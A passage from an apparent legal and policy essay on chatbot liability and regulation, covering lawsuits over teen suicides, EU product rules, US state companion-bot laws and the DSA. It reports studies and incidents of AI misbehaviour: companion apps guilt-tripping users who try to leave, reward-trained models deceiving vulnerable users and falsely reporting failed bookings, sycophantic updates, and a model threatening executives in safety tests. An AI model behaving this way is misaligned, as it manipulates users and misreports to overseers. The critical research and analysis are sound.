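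Two of her rulings matter beyond the case. She held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, because the defendants had not convinced her that words strung together by a language model are speech. Conway left that question open, though people sometimes report that she ruled AI output is not speech. She also accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech.

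Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no appeals court will decide the question in this case.

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged sixteen. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death, offered to write a suicide note and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to intervene. They claim defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says that Adam had been suicidal for years, that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than a hundred times and that he broke the company's terms of use.

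These remain competing accounts. When Florida described Adam's death in its own complaint in June 2026, it quoted his parents' complaint rather than a court's findings. California's courts are now handling many similar suits against OpenAI together. Bernard and Hendrix report that the organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen such suits before adding four more in October.

### Defect, causation and foreseeability

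According to Florida's complaint, Sam Nelson, a young man from Texas, died in 2025 after ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine the supplement kratom with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. His parents have sued. If the account is accurate, ChatGPT gave a false answer that had nothing to do with selling anything, which is the type consumer law handles worst.

The parents must first show a defect. Courts in many states ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its risks outweighed its benefits given the alternatives. One wrong answer is not enough by itself, because any system that answers millions of questions will get some wrong. The parents would do better to show that OpenAI could, at a reasonable cost, have made ChatGPT refuse to recommend drug combinations. They could also argue that OpenAI failed to warn users adequately.

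An older obstacle is a 1991 case in which a federal appeals court in California rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be one. A chatbot is software whose output is mostly ideas and advice, so both sides in a lawsuit over a chatbot's output can cite the ruling.

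*Causation* requires that the defect made a difference and that its connection to the harm was close enough in law. Chat logs give families unusually good evidence of what the product told someone and when, but they can't show what that person would have done with a better answer. Suicide raises a further problem because courts have traditionally treated it as an independent act that breaks the chain of responsibility. Many courts make exceptions, for example where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or could have foreseen it.

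*Foreseeability* concerns the general kind of harm. In most negligence cases, it is enough that a reasonable developer would have expected people to ask about drugs and sometimes follow bad advice. OpenAI did not need to predict the exact words its model would generate for Sam Nelson. Companies will find it increasingly hard to deny that they knew of such risks. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Because the estimate came out after Adam Raine died, it is better evidence in later cases than in his.

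### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) settles one of these arguments by treating software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules, so people may dispute which rules apply to apps that launched before the deadline but changed substantially afterwards. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

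An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. In judging this, courts consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that still controls its software through updates can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after release.

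The new directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

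Compensable damage now expressly includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". If Dana developed clinical depression and could connect it to Juno's design, she might have a claim. Neither her distress on the night she tried to leave nor the wasted hour would be enough without a recognised medical condition. The directive also excludes purely financial loss, so it would not refund her subscription or compensate the customer with the coat.

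Product liability law is harder to apply to false information. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A woman followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble confirms that information is not a product. A developer will argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is information too. The better view is probably that the product is the software that generated the answer, but courts have not yet decided this.

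### The directive that the EU withdrew

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who fell outside these rules. It would have made it easier to sue someone who negligently caused harm through AI. It could have covered financial loss and discrimination where national law allowed claims for them.

The proposal addressed cases in which a victim could prove that a developer neglected a safety duty and that its system then produced a harmful output, but couldn't prove that the neglect caused the output, because that happened inside the model. A court could have presumed the causal link if it was reasonably likely, and the developer could have tried to rebut it. For systems outside the AI Act's high-risk list, the court would have done so only if it considered the link excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered companies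 to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among the governments and Parliament. It withdrew the proposal later that year. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough. That argument is stronger for physical injuries than for bad advice.

The directive could have spared the evicted tenant from proving how the developer's carelessness led to its chatbot's answer. She would still have had to show that the developer breached a duty of care meant to protect people like her, and that the answer, rather than some other problem with her case, caused her to lose her home. Without the directive, she must prove every step under her own country's negligence law, or show that the developer broke a contract with her.

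## Which rules protect users from emotional pressure and coercion by chatbots?

Juno's reply to Dana is invented, but real companion apps generate very similar ones. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye. In three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye before leaving in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and did so more often in longer ones.

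### Replies to a goodbye

The researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than real customers, wrote the user's side, although the paper's abstract calls the farewells "real". After four exchanges, the researchers sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two researchers then judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they nearly always agreed.

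On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

About a third of the manipulative replies told the user that they were leaving too soon. A fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, as Juno's did, and another fifth pressed the user to answer a question. Others tempted the user with something they would miss by leaving, or ignored the goodbye. In 13%, the chatbot's character refused to let the user leave, for example by grabbing their arm.

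To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. People who got a neutral farewell sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who got it sent 3.6 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. (The paper describes the increase in messages as "up to 14x", though these averages give nearly 16.)

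A plea like Juno's had a much smaller effect. When Jessie told people "I exist solely for you" and begged them to stay, they stayed for 42 seconds, 26 seconds longer than the neutral group. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. So the study gives good evidence that apps put pressure on users, but not that the pressure typically keeps them for an extra hour. It may underestimate the effect on someone like Dana, who has talked to Juno for six months. Guilt played no detectable part in the experiment, perhaps because people feel little guilt about leaving a chatbot they met 15 minutes earlier.

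In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these farewells and rated the company behind it. Pleas and physical restraint made them more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply had neither effect, although it had kept people talking the longest. This is a problem for regulators that wait for complaints, because users will mostly complain about the cruder tactics.

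### Aggressive practices in European law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has had a rule on pressure since 2005. A commercial practice is *aggressive* if:

1. the trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence;
2. this significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct regarding a product, or is likely to; and
3. it leads her, or is likely to lead her, to a transactional decision she would not otherwise have made.

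The directive doesn't define harassment, and it says only that coercion includes physical force. *Undue influence* means exploiting a position of power over consumers to pressure them, with or without threats, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Courts must consider the timing and persistence of the practice, any threatening or abusive language, and any unreasonable obstacles to ending a contract. They must also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

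Several of these factors count against Juno's company. Juno's plea came just as Dana was about to delete the app, and Dana's divorce could well qualify as a serious misfortune. But the company will say it did not knowingly exploit the divorce, because no employee had read her conversations. A court would have to decide whether a company is aware of what its software has stored and used.

The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, with no need to show their effect on anyone. One is explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if she doesn't buy. Juno's plea works similarly, by making the customer responsible for the seller's welfare. However, the ban covers jobs and livelihoods, not loneliness, so an authority would have to prove all three conditions.

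The third condition limits the rule to commercial decisions. Dana's renewed subscription meets it if the plea caused her to renew. The extra hour might too, because the European Commission considers that continuing to use a service can be a transactional decision. The rule would clearly cover a chatbot that threatened to reveal a customer's secrets if she cancelled, much as some models have threatened fictional executives in safety tests. If Juno spent the hour pressing Dana not to call her sister, that could hurt her more than paying for another month. But it would not concern buying, keeping or using a product unless a lawyer could show that isolating her was a way to keep her as a customer.

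This limit comes from the directive's purpose, which is to protect consumers' economic interests. It leaves health and safety to other laws.

### Twelve state laws

US federal law has no separate rule on aggressive practices, and emotional harm alone is not ordinarily enough to make a practice unfair, so states have written their own laws for chatbots. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare the twelve that states had passed by 1 September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by then, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

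The laws have four main types of duty:

- **Disclosure.** Providers must tell users that they are talking to AI. Some states require this only at the start, while others require reminders during long conversations.
- **Protection of minors.** Ten of the twelve laws have extra rules for users under 18. These generally require reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for spending more time on the app.
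- **Crisis protocols.** Providers must detect signs that a user is considering suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help. Some states add eating disorders or violence towards others.
- **Limits on posing as a professional.** Several states forbid chatbots to claim to be mental health professionals. Colorado extends this to doctors, dietitians and lawyers.

The disclosure and crisis rules generally cover adults. New York's first companion law has applied to users of any age since 5 November 2025. It requires providers to detect signs of suicidal thinking and to interrupt long sessions with regular notices, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. California's duty to disclose applies only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, as the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026)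 shows. Like the EU's Article 50, it may therefore not require Juno's company to tell Dana anything.

Crisis protocols are probably the most useful of these duties for adults, because they can get someone to a helpline in time. Oregon requires a further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if a user keeps talking about suicide after seeing the first referral. But crisis protocols don't help a user who is under pressure without being suicidal, as Dana was when she tried to delete Juno.

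The laws also differ in which products they cover. Most apply only to chatbots that have humanlike features and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt business uses or other narrow functions, such as a character in a video game. These definitions are worth a lot of money to developers of general-purpose chatbots, and McQue reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) that technology companies are trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products.

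### Intent, capability and claims to be human

Texas has a broader rule in its general AI law of 2025, in force since 1 January 2026. It prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The rule protects adults as well as children and isn't limited to companion chatbots. The attorney general enforces it but must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. The penalty for a violation that the company can't fix is between $80,000 and $200,000.

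The word "intentionally" makes the Texas rule nearly useless against unplanned behaviour. Suppose a company tunes a chatbot to agree with users, and it agrees with a despairing man that he should kill himself. Nobody at the company wanted that, so Texas would struggle to prove intent. The rule would work better against someone who builds a chatbot to push people towards suicide, but that person is probably breaking other laws already. The rule also would not cover Juno's plea, which did not encourage Dana to hurt anyone.

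From 2027, a provider in Connecticut may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. These include offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions, and Tobey and colleagues note that the list is longer than those in other states. The state doesn't have to show what the company intended, or that the chatbot has already harmed a child.

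A persistent enough user can draw a large language model into almost any conversation, so a strict court could find that nearly every companion chatbot fails Connecticut's test. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" may soften the test, since a company can hardly foresee every strange conversation. But the more a company tests its model, the more it can foresee, so the rule could discourage careful testing. California's legislature passed a similar bill, *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of specified harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared that it would end up banning minors from using these products altogether.

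Unusually, Washington's law requires providers to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, including adults. Several other states prohibit this only with minors. An inspector can easily check compliance by asking the chatbot whether it is human. However, the rule would not affect Juno's plea, because Juno never claimed to be human.

### New York's twelve forbidden features

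New York went much further in a second law, Senate Bill 9051-B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a chatbot has "unsafe" features if its design leads it, at any point in a conversation, to do one of the following:

1. suggest that it is human or alive, or that it has human emotions, even in the role of a fictional character;
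2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
3. offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals, whether or not the user asked for them;
4. engage in flattery or sycophancy;
5. raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
6. use health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
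7. deceive minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature;
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors in some other way that the attorney general has identified in regulations;
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
10. encourage the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from other people or avoid seeking help;
11. optimise engagement in a way that overrides its own safety guardrails; or
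12. produce sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material.

If Dana were fourteen, Juno's reply that it would be lonely would almost certainly be illegal under this law, because it suggests a human emotion, makes an emotional appeal and implies a personal relationship. The attorney general would not have to prove that the company intended any of this, that Dana believed Juno or that she suffered harm. Even the ban on deceiving minors requires only output with a "capacity or tendency to deceive", and it expressly protects "credulous and unthinking minors", so the reasonable-consumer test would not help the company.

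The law's breadth will also cause problems. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said several categories are broad or undefined and questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks which of two opening sentences is better for her essay, and the chatbot replies that it prefers the second and that the sentence is beautifully written. That reply may contain both a personal opinion and flattery, and the law defines neither term. The law also has no exception for a company that took reasonable care.

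The rule on memory would rightly prevent Juno from using a teenager's old confidences to keep her talking, but it could also do some harm. A boy who told a chatbot on Monday that he was thinking of suicide may return on Wednesday and ask about painkillers, and the bill has no exception for using Monday's conversation to protect him.

The ban on optimising engagement is weaker. It applies only when engagement overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, and the company chooses those guardrails, so the ban does little to restrict a company that sets few of them.

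The twelve categories in New York's law may also fail to cover the most effective reply in the farewell experiment, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." It contains no flattery, no claim to have feelings and no obvious emotional appeal. The attorney general could probably cover it by adding a category in regulations.

#### Scope and age checks

The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts its answers to the user. It exempts customer service chatbots, and tools for efficiency, research or technical help, but only if they cannot answer questions on other topics. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally. The wording appears to include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) also supports a broad reading, but notes that no ruling or regulation has settled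 the question.

A company may offer the unsafe features only if it has checked the user's age by a permitted method and does not know that the user is a minor. It may accept a user's word that she is under 18, but not that she is an adult. Until the state's regulations are in force, the company must offer more than one method of checking. At least one must either work without government identification or let the user remain anonymous to the company. The company must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires the company to keep it.

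The Business Council complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill contradicted itself, because it required age checks but defined a protected minor as someone the company actually knows is under 18. The final text keeps both provisions, but they can work together. A company that hasn't checked a user's age is in breach whatever it knows, while one that has checked properly is in breach only if it learns that the user is a child. But a fifteen-year-old who fools the check loses the law's protection until the company finds out.

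#### Penalties

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum civil penalty is $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order a company to pay damages, give up its profits and destroy algorithms it trained on unlawfully obtained data. The bill does not specify whether violations are counted by message, conversation or user. If a chatbot sends ten flattering messages to each of 1,000 teenagers, the maximum penalty is $25 million if the court counts users and $250 million if it counts messages.

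The bill takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse calls this a short turnaround for companies. Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave 1 June instead, but could not reconcile that date with the bill. Companies do not have to comply yet under either date.

### California's risk assessments and audits

California's new law, SB 1119, relies more on companies' own procedures. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. According to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, the law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, and OpenAI supported it.

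Before a company releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, it must assess the risks to children, document how it tested for them and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The risks include physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. If the company admits children, it must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen types of behaviour. Many of these resemble New York's, but California's wording is usually narrower:

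| | New York (S9051-B) | California (SB 1119) |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Any flattery or sycophancy | Excessive praise that is out of proportion to the context |
| Claims to have feelings | Forbidden | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent them |
| Memory | No health or personal information from earlier sessions | Off unless a parent turns it on, with an exception for safety |
| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours per day, unless a parent changes them |
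| Users of unknown age | Company may not offer them unsafe features | Company must determine their age or protect them as children |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Certain public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm or their parents |

California also forbids some sales tactics that New York does not mention, such as soliciting purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging a child from taking breaks. This rule would cover the plea and the grabbed arm in the farewell study, and probably the "one more thing" reply.

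If a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by a child, the company can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child an easy way to contact a crisis line. Some news reports said that the company must alert parents when its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, which is stricter than what the text requires. The company must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

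#### The audit

An independent auditor must examine whether the company has established and followed policies that comply with the law. The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury, so they have a personal reason to be careful. But the audit mainly covers the company's procedures, so it may not reveal whether children who use the chatbot sleep badly or stop seeing their friends.

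The audit reports are also largely secret. Under the final law, the attorney general can obtain a report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. He may therefore need grounds for suspicion from another source before he can read a report, even though the report is the most likely place to find them. An earlier version of the bill would have sent him every report within 90 days, required an annual public summary, and let families seek punitive damages, according to the legislative history published by CalMatters (2026).

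California's duty to assess each substantial change suits chatbots better than New York's list in one respect, because a model's behaviour changes with every update and an assessment can catch problems that no legislator has named. But it depends heavily on the company testing honestly. Officials can check compliance with New York's list from outside, by opening an account as a teenager and reading what the chatbot writes. A state could sensibly adopt both approaches.

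### China's rules on human-like AI

China has gone further than any American state in regulating how companion services treat adults. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services in December 2025. It and other government bodies issued the final version in April 2026, which appears to have taken effect on 15 July.

The draft covered products that simulate human personality and communication and interact emotionally with users. It barred providers from designing these products to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent. Providers had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and have a human take over if someone explicitly mentioned suicide. The draft also prohibited emotional manipulation and using "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions.

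The draft also required services that offer emotional companionship to provide an easy way out, and barred them from obstructing users who wanted to leave. If a user asked to leave, by pressing a button or typing certain words, the service had to stop promptly. This is close to a ban on the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. It would apply to Dana although she is an adult, and nobody would have to prove that she suffered harm or made a commercial decision.

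The draft had serious drawbacks. Providers would have had to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, so a rule against exploiting people's feelings would have made companies monitor those feelings closely. The draft also prohibited content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, which would have given officials broad power over what people can discuss with a chatbot. Terms such as "emotional trap" are no clearer than New York's "emotional appeals", and Chinese companies have less opportunity to challenge a regulator's interpretation in court. But another country could adopt the rule about leaving without the rest of the draft.

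### What adults get

An American adult who talks to a companion chatbot usually has a right to know that it is AI and to get a referral in a crisis. Some states also bar the chatbot from posing as a therapist. The rules on flattery, simulated feelings and emotional dependence mostly protect minors.

Lawmakers have reasons to focus these protections on children, who are easier to influence and whom voters of both parties want to protect. Free-speech objections are also stronger when a law restricts what adults can read. Adults may want a chatbot that acts as a romantic partner or remembers their divorce, and can reasonably resent lawmakers who take it away.

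Still, the age limit doesn't match the evidence well. The participants in the farewell experiments were adults, with an average age in the forties, and De Freitas and colleagues leave teenagers to future research. Teenagers may well be more susceptible, but the experiments show that these tactics affect adults. A rule for adults could also be much narrower than New York's list. It could allow romance, memory and flattery but require a chatbot to let people leave when they say they want to.

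For now, adults may benefit from rules meant for children if a company does not know their age. In California, a company that does not want to check ages must give everyone the child protections. In New York, the company can give Dana the pleading version of Juno if she proves she is an adult. If she declines to prove her age, she could get a version without the pleading, provided the company allows unverified users.

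## Who answers when a system is built to maximise engagement or profit?

Juno's company tuned its model to raise daily minutes per user, and the plea to Dana was one result. New York has banned such pleas to children, along with flattering them, but further tuning towards the same target may produce other ways of holding people's attention. A law that restricted the target itself would avoid that problem, but it is unclear whether legislators could write one.

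### How a target can produce deception

A company usually can't measure what it wants from a system, such as good advice, so it trains the system on a *proxy* that is easier to count, such as clicks, ratings or sales. Training then makes any behaviour that raises the proxy more common, regardless of why it works.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether to leave their jobs and trade cryptocurrency. If it answers frankly, 70 click the thumbs-up button, compared with 74 if it praises their courage. A developer who trains on those clicks will get a model that praises people's courage. Some of the users may lose their savings the following year, but the training data will still contain their thumbs-up. This is reward hacking in which the model is scored on people's reactions instead of a set of tests.

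A proxy measure such as sales doesn't always reward deception. A shop's chatbot that lies about a coat may sell more coats this week, but some customers will return them, so lying raises the score by less if the shop subtracts returns. The danger is greatest when the harm from a false statement comes after the score is measured or falls on someone other than the business, because the score then leaves it out.

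### Training on simulated people

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested what happens when developers train models on feedback from users as well as from paid raters. The experiments simulated the users and rewarded models for pleasing them. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. In one setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through.

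In some runs, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else, which makes spot checks unreliable. An auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of seeing no vulnerable users. Extra safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad outputs, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

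The study shows that a model can learn through training to identify users who reward such behaviour, if they exist. It can't show how many real people would do so, because the researchers decided how the vulnerable users in the study would react.

A year later, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) looked at competition for an audience. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different personalities who chose between them. They then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, "text feedback", they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions. GPT-4o then checked new outputs for false or harmful content.

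These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Outputs with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
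| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The false claims were often small, and the models made them despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and both increased in both models.

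The paper's abstract makes the pattern look more consistent than it is by combining figures from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the run with that gain, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. Some of the increases may also be noise. If Llama wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, its misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily happen by chance. Qwen's rise from about 17 false posts to 49 is much less likely to be noise.

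El and Zou call this a bargain in which a model gives up honesty for success, but some of the results don't fit that description. Qwen misrepresented more products but sold hardly any more of them, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. In a test with human participants, people preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons. The gain in persuasion therefore carried over to humans, but the test doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them. The safer conclusion is that training a model for an audience's approval often increases false claims as a side effect, and that telling the model to be truthful does not reliably prevent this.

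### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Users posted examples of absurd praise, and the company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

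The cause was close to what Williams and Carroll had simulated. OpenAI had given too much weight to immediate thumbs-up ratings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Before the release, a trial with a small group of users had gone well, but some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the quantitative results.

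OpenAI withdrew the update quickly and published more about the mistake than most companies would. It withdrew the update because the flattery was so obvious that people ridiculed it. If the model had flattered only the 2% of users most susceptible to flattery, far fewer people would have shared screenshots of it, and it might still be in use.

### Risk duties for Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to making a company answer for its system's objective. Its heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including harm to children and to users' physical and mental well-being, and consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable,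 proportionate and effective measures against these risks, which can include changing the algorithm. An independent auditor checks compliance each year.

Two other articles also apply to smaller platforms, though not to the smallest firms. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Article 25 prohibits *dark patterns*, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. However, it exempts practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers, which include much of what platforms do to consumers.

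Regulators have been slow to enforce the rules, but they have acted against designs that hold people's attention. In 2024 TikTok withdrew an EU scheme that gave users vouchers and gift cards for tasks such as watching videos, after the European Commission objected that the company had launched it without assessing the risk of addiction. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its blue tick, which misled people about whose identity X had verified.

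The most important case concerns TikTok's main feed. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that features such as infinite scroll put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A second finding, on the protection of minors, followed in July.

The third came on 6 November and concerned "rabbit holes". The feed recommends more videos about sadness, isolation or body image as a user interacts with them, as happened to the sleepless teenager. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials told journalists that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system before. One said the investigation was "addressing a business model".

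Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission accuses TikTok of assessing risk inadequately and doing too little to reduce it. Under the DSA, a platform could still maximise watch time if it studied the consequences properly and put effective safeguards in place. TikTok's own risk assessments had already identified some of the problems. This helps the Commission's case, but it may also encourage other companies to write vaguer assessments.

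TikTok can still contest all three findings. The maximum fine is 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025. The Commission opened its investigation in February 2024 and has spent nearly three years on one company's design without a final decision on the feed. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) draws on Amnesty International's research into the feed and argues for binding design rules instead of minor adjustments. The delay supports this argument. The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could include such rules.

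#### Does the DSA cover chatbots?

The EU's Digital Services Act covers at least one AI chatbot, ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The company will then have to assess and reduce risks including those to users' mental well-being.

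The designation depends on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission starts supervising the service. A particularly awkward question is whether OpenAI must assess conversations in which ChatGPT does not search, such as one with a user who wants sympathy. The Commission's announcement refers to risks from the service and its algorithmic systems, which could include those conversations. But the law defines a search engine by its searches, so OpenAI could argue that they are excluded. The articles on dark patterns and on explaining recommender systems apply to online platforms, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not trigger them.

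Juno's company would probably owe none of these duties, even if it had 100 million European users. The DSA defines a platform as a service that stores what its users provide and disseminates it to the public, and Dana's conversations are private.

### California's ban on addictive features

California forbids particular features. Its first such law, SB 976 of 2024, prohibits services from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The second, AB 1709, became law on 10 September 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. It will bar social media platforms from providing addictive features to anyone under 16 and require them to take reasonable measures to ensure they don't. The bill originally barred under-16s from having accounts, but legislators narrowed it.

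CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026) lists addictive feeds and autoplay as psychologically exploitative features "intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use", and the attorney general can add other features by regulation. The definition therefore includes the company's objective, which is unusual. Platforms could dispute this intent by saying that they design their feeds to show people what they like, and use engagement only to measure whether people like it.

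Meta, Google and TikTok each sued in early November to block the California law before it takes effect. All three rely on the First Amendment, and Meta complains that the state would become the "editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). Before the bill passed, the digital rights group EFF argued that it was broad enough to amount to a full social media ban for teenagers. That argument may apply better to TikTok, which consists largely of recommendations, than to a network that people use mainly to follow their friends.

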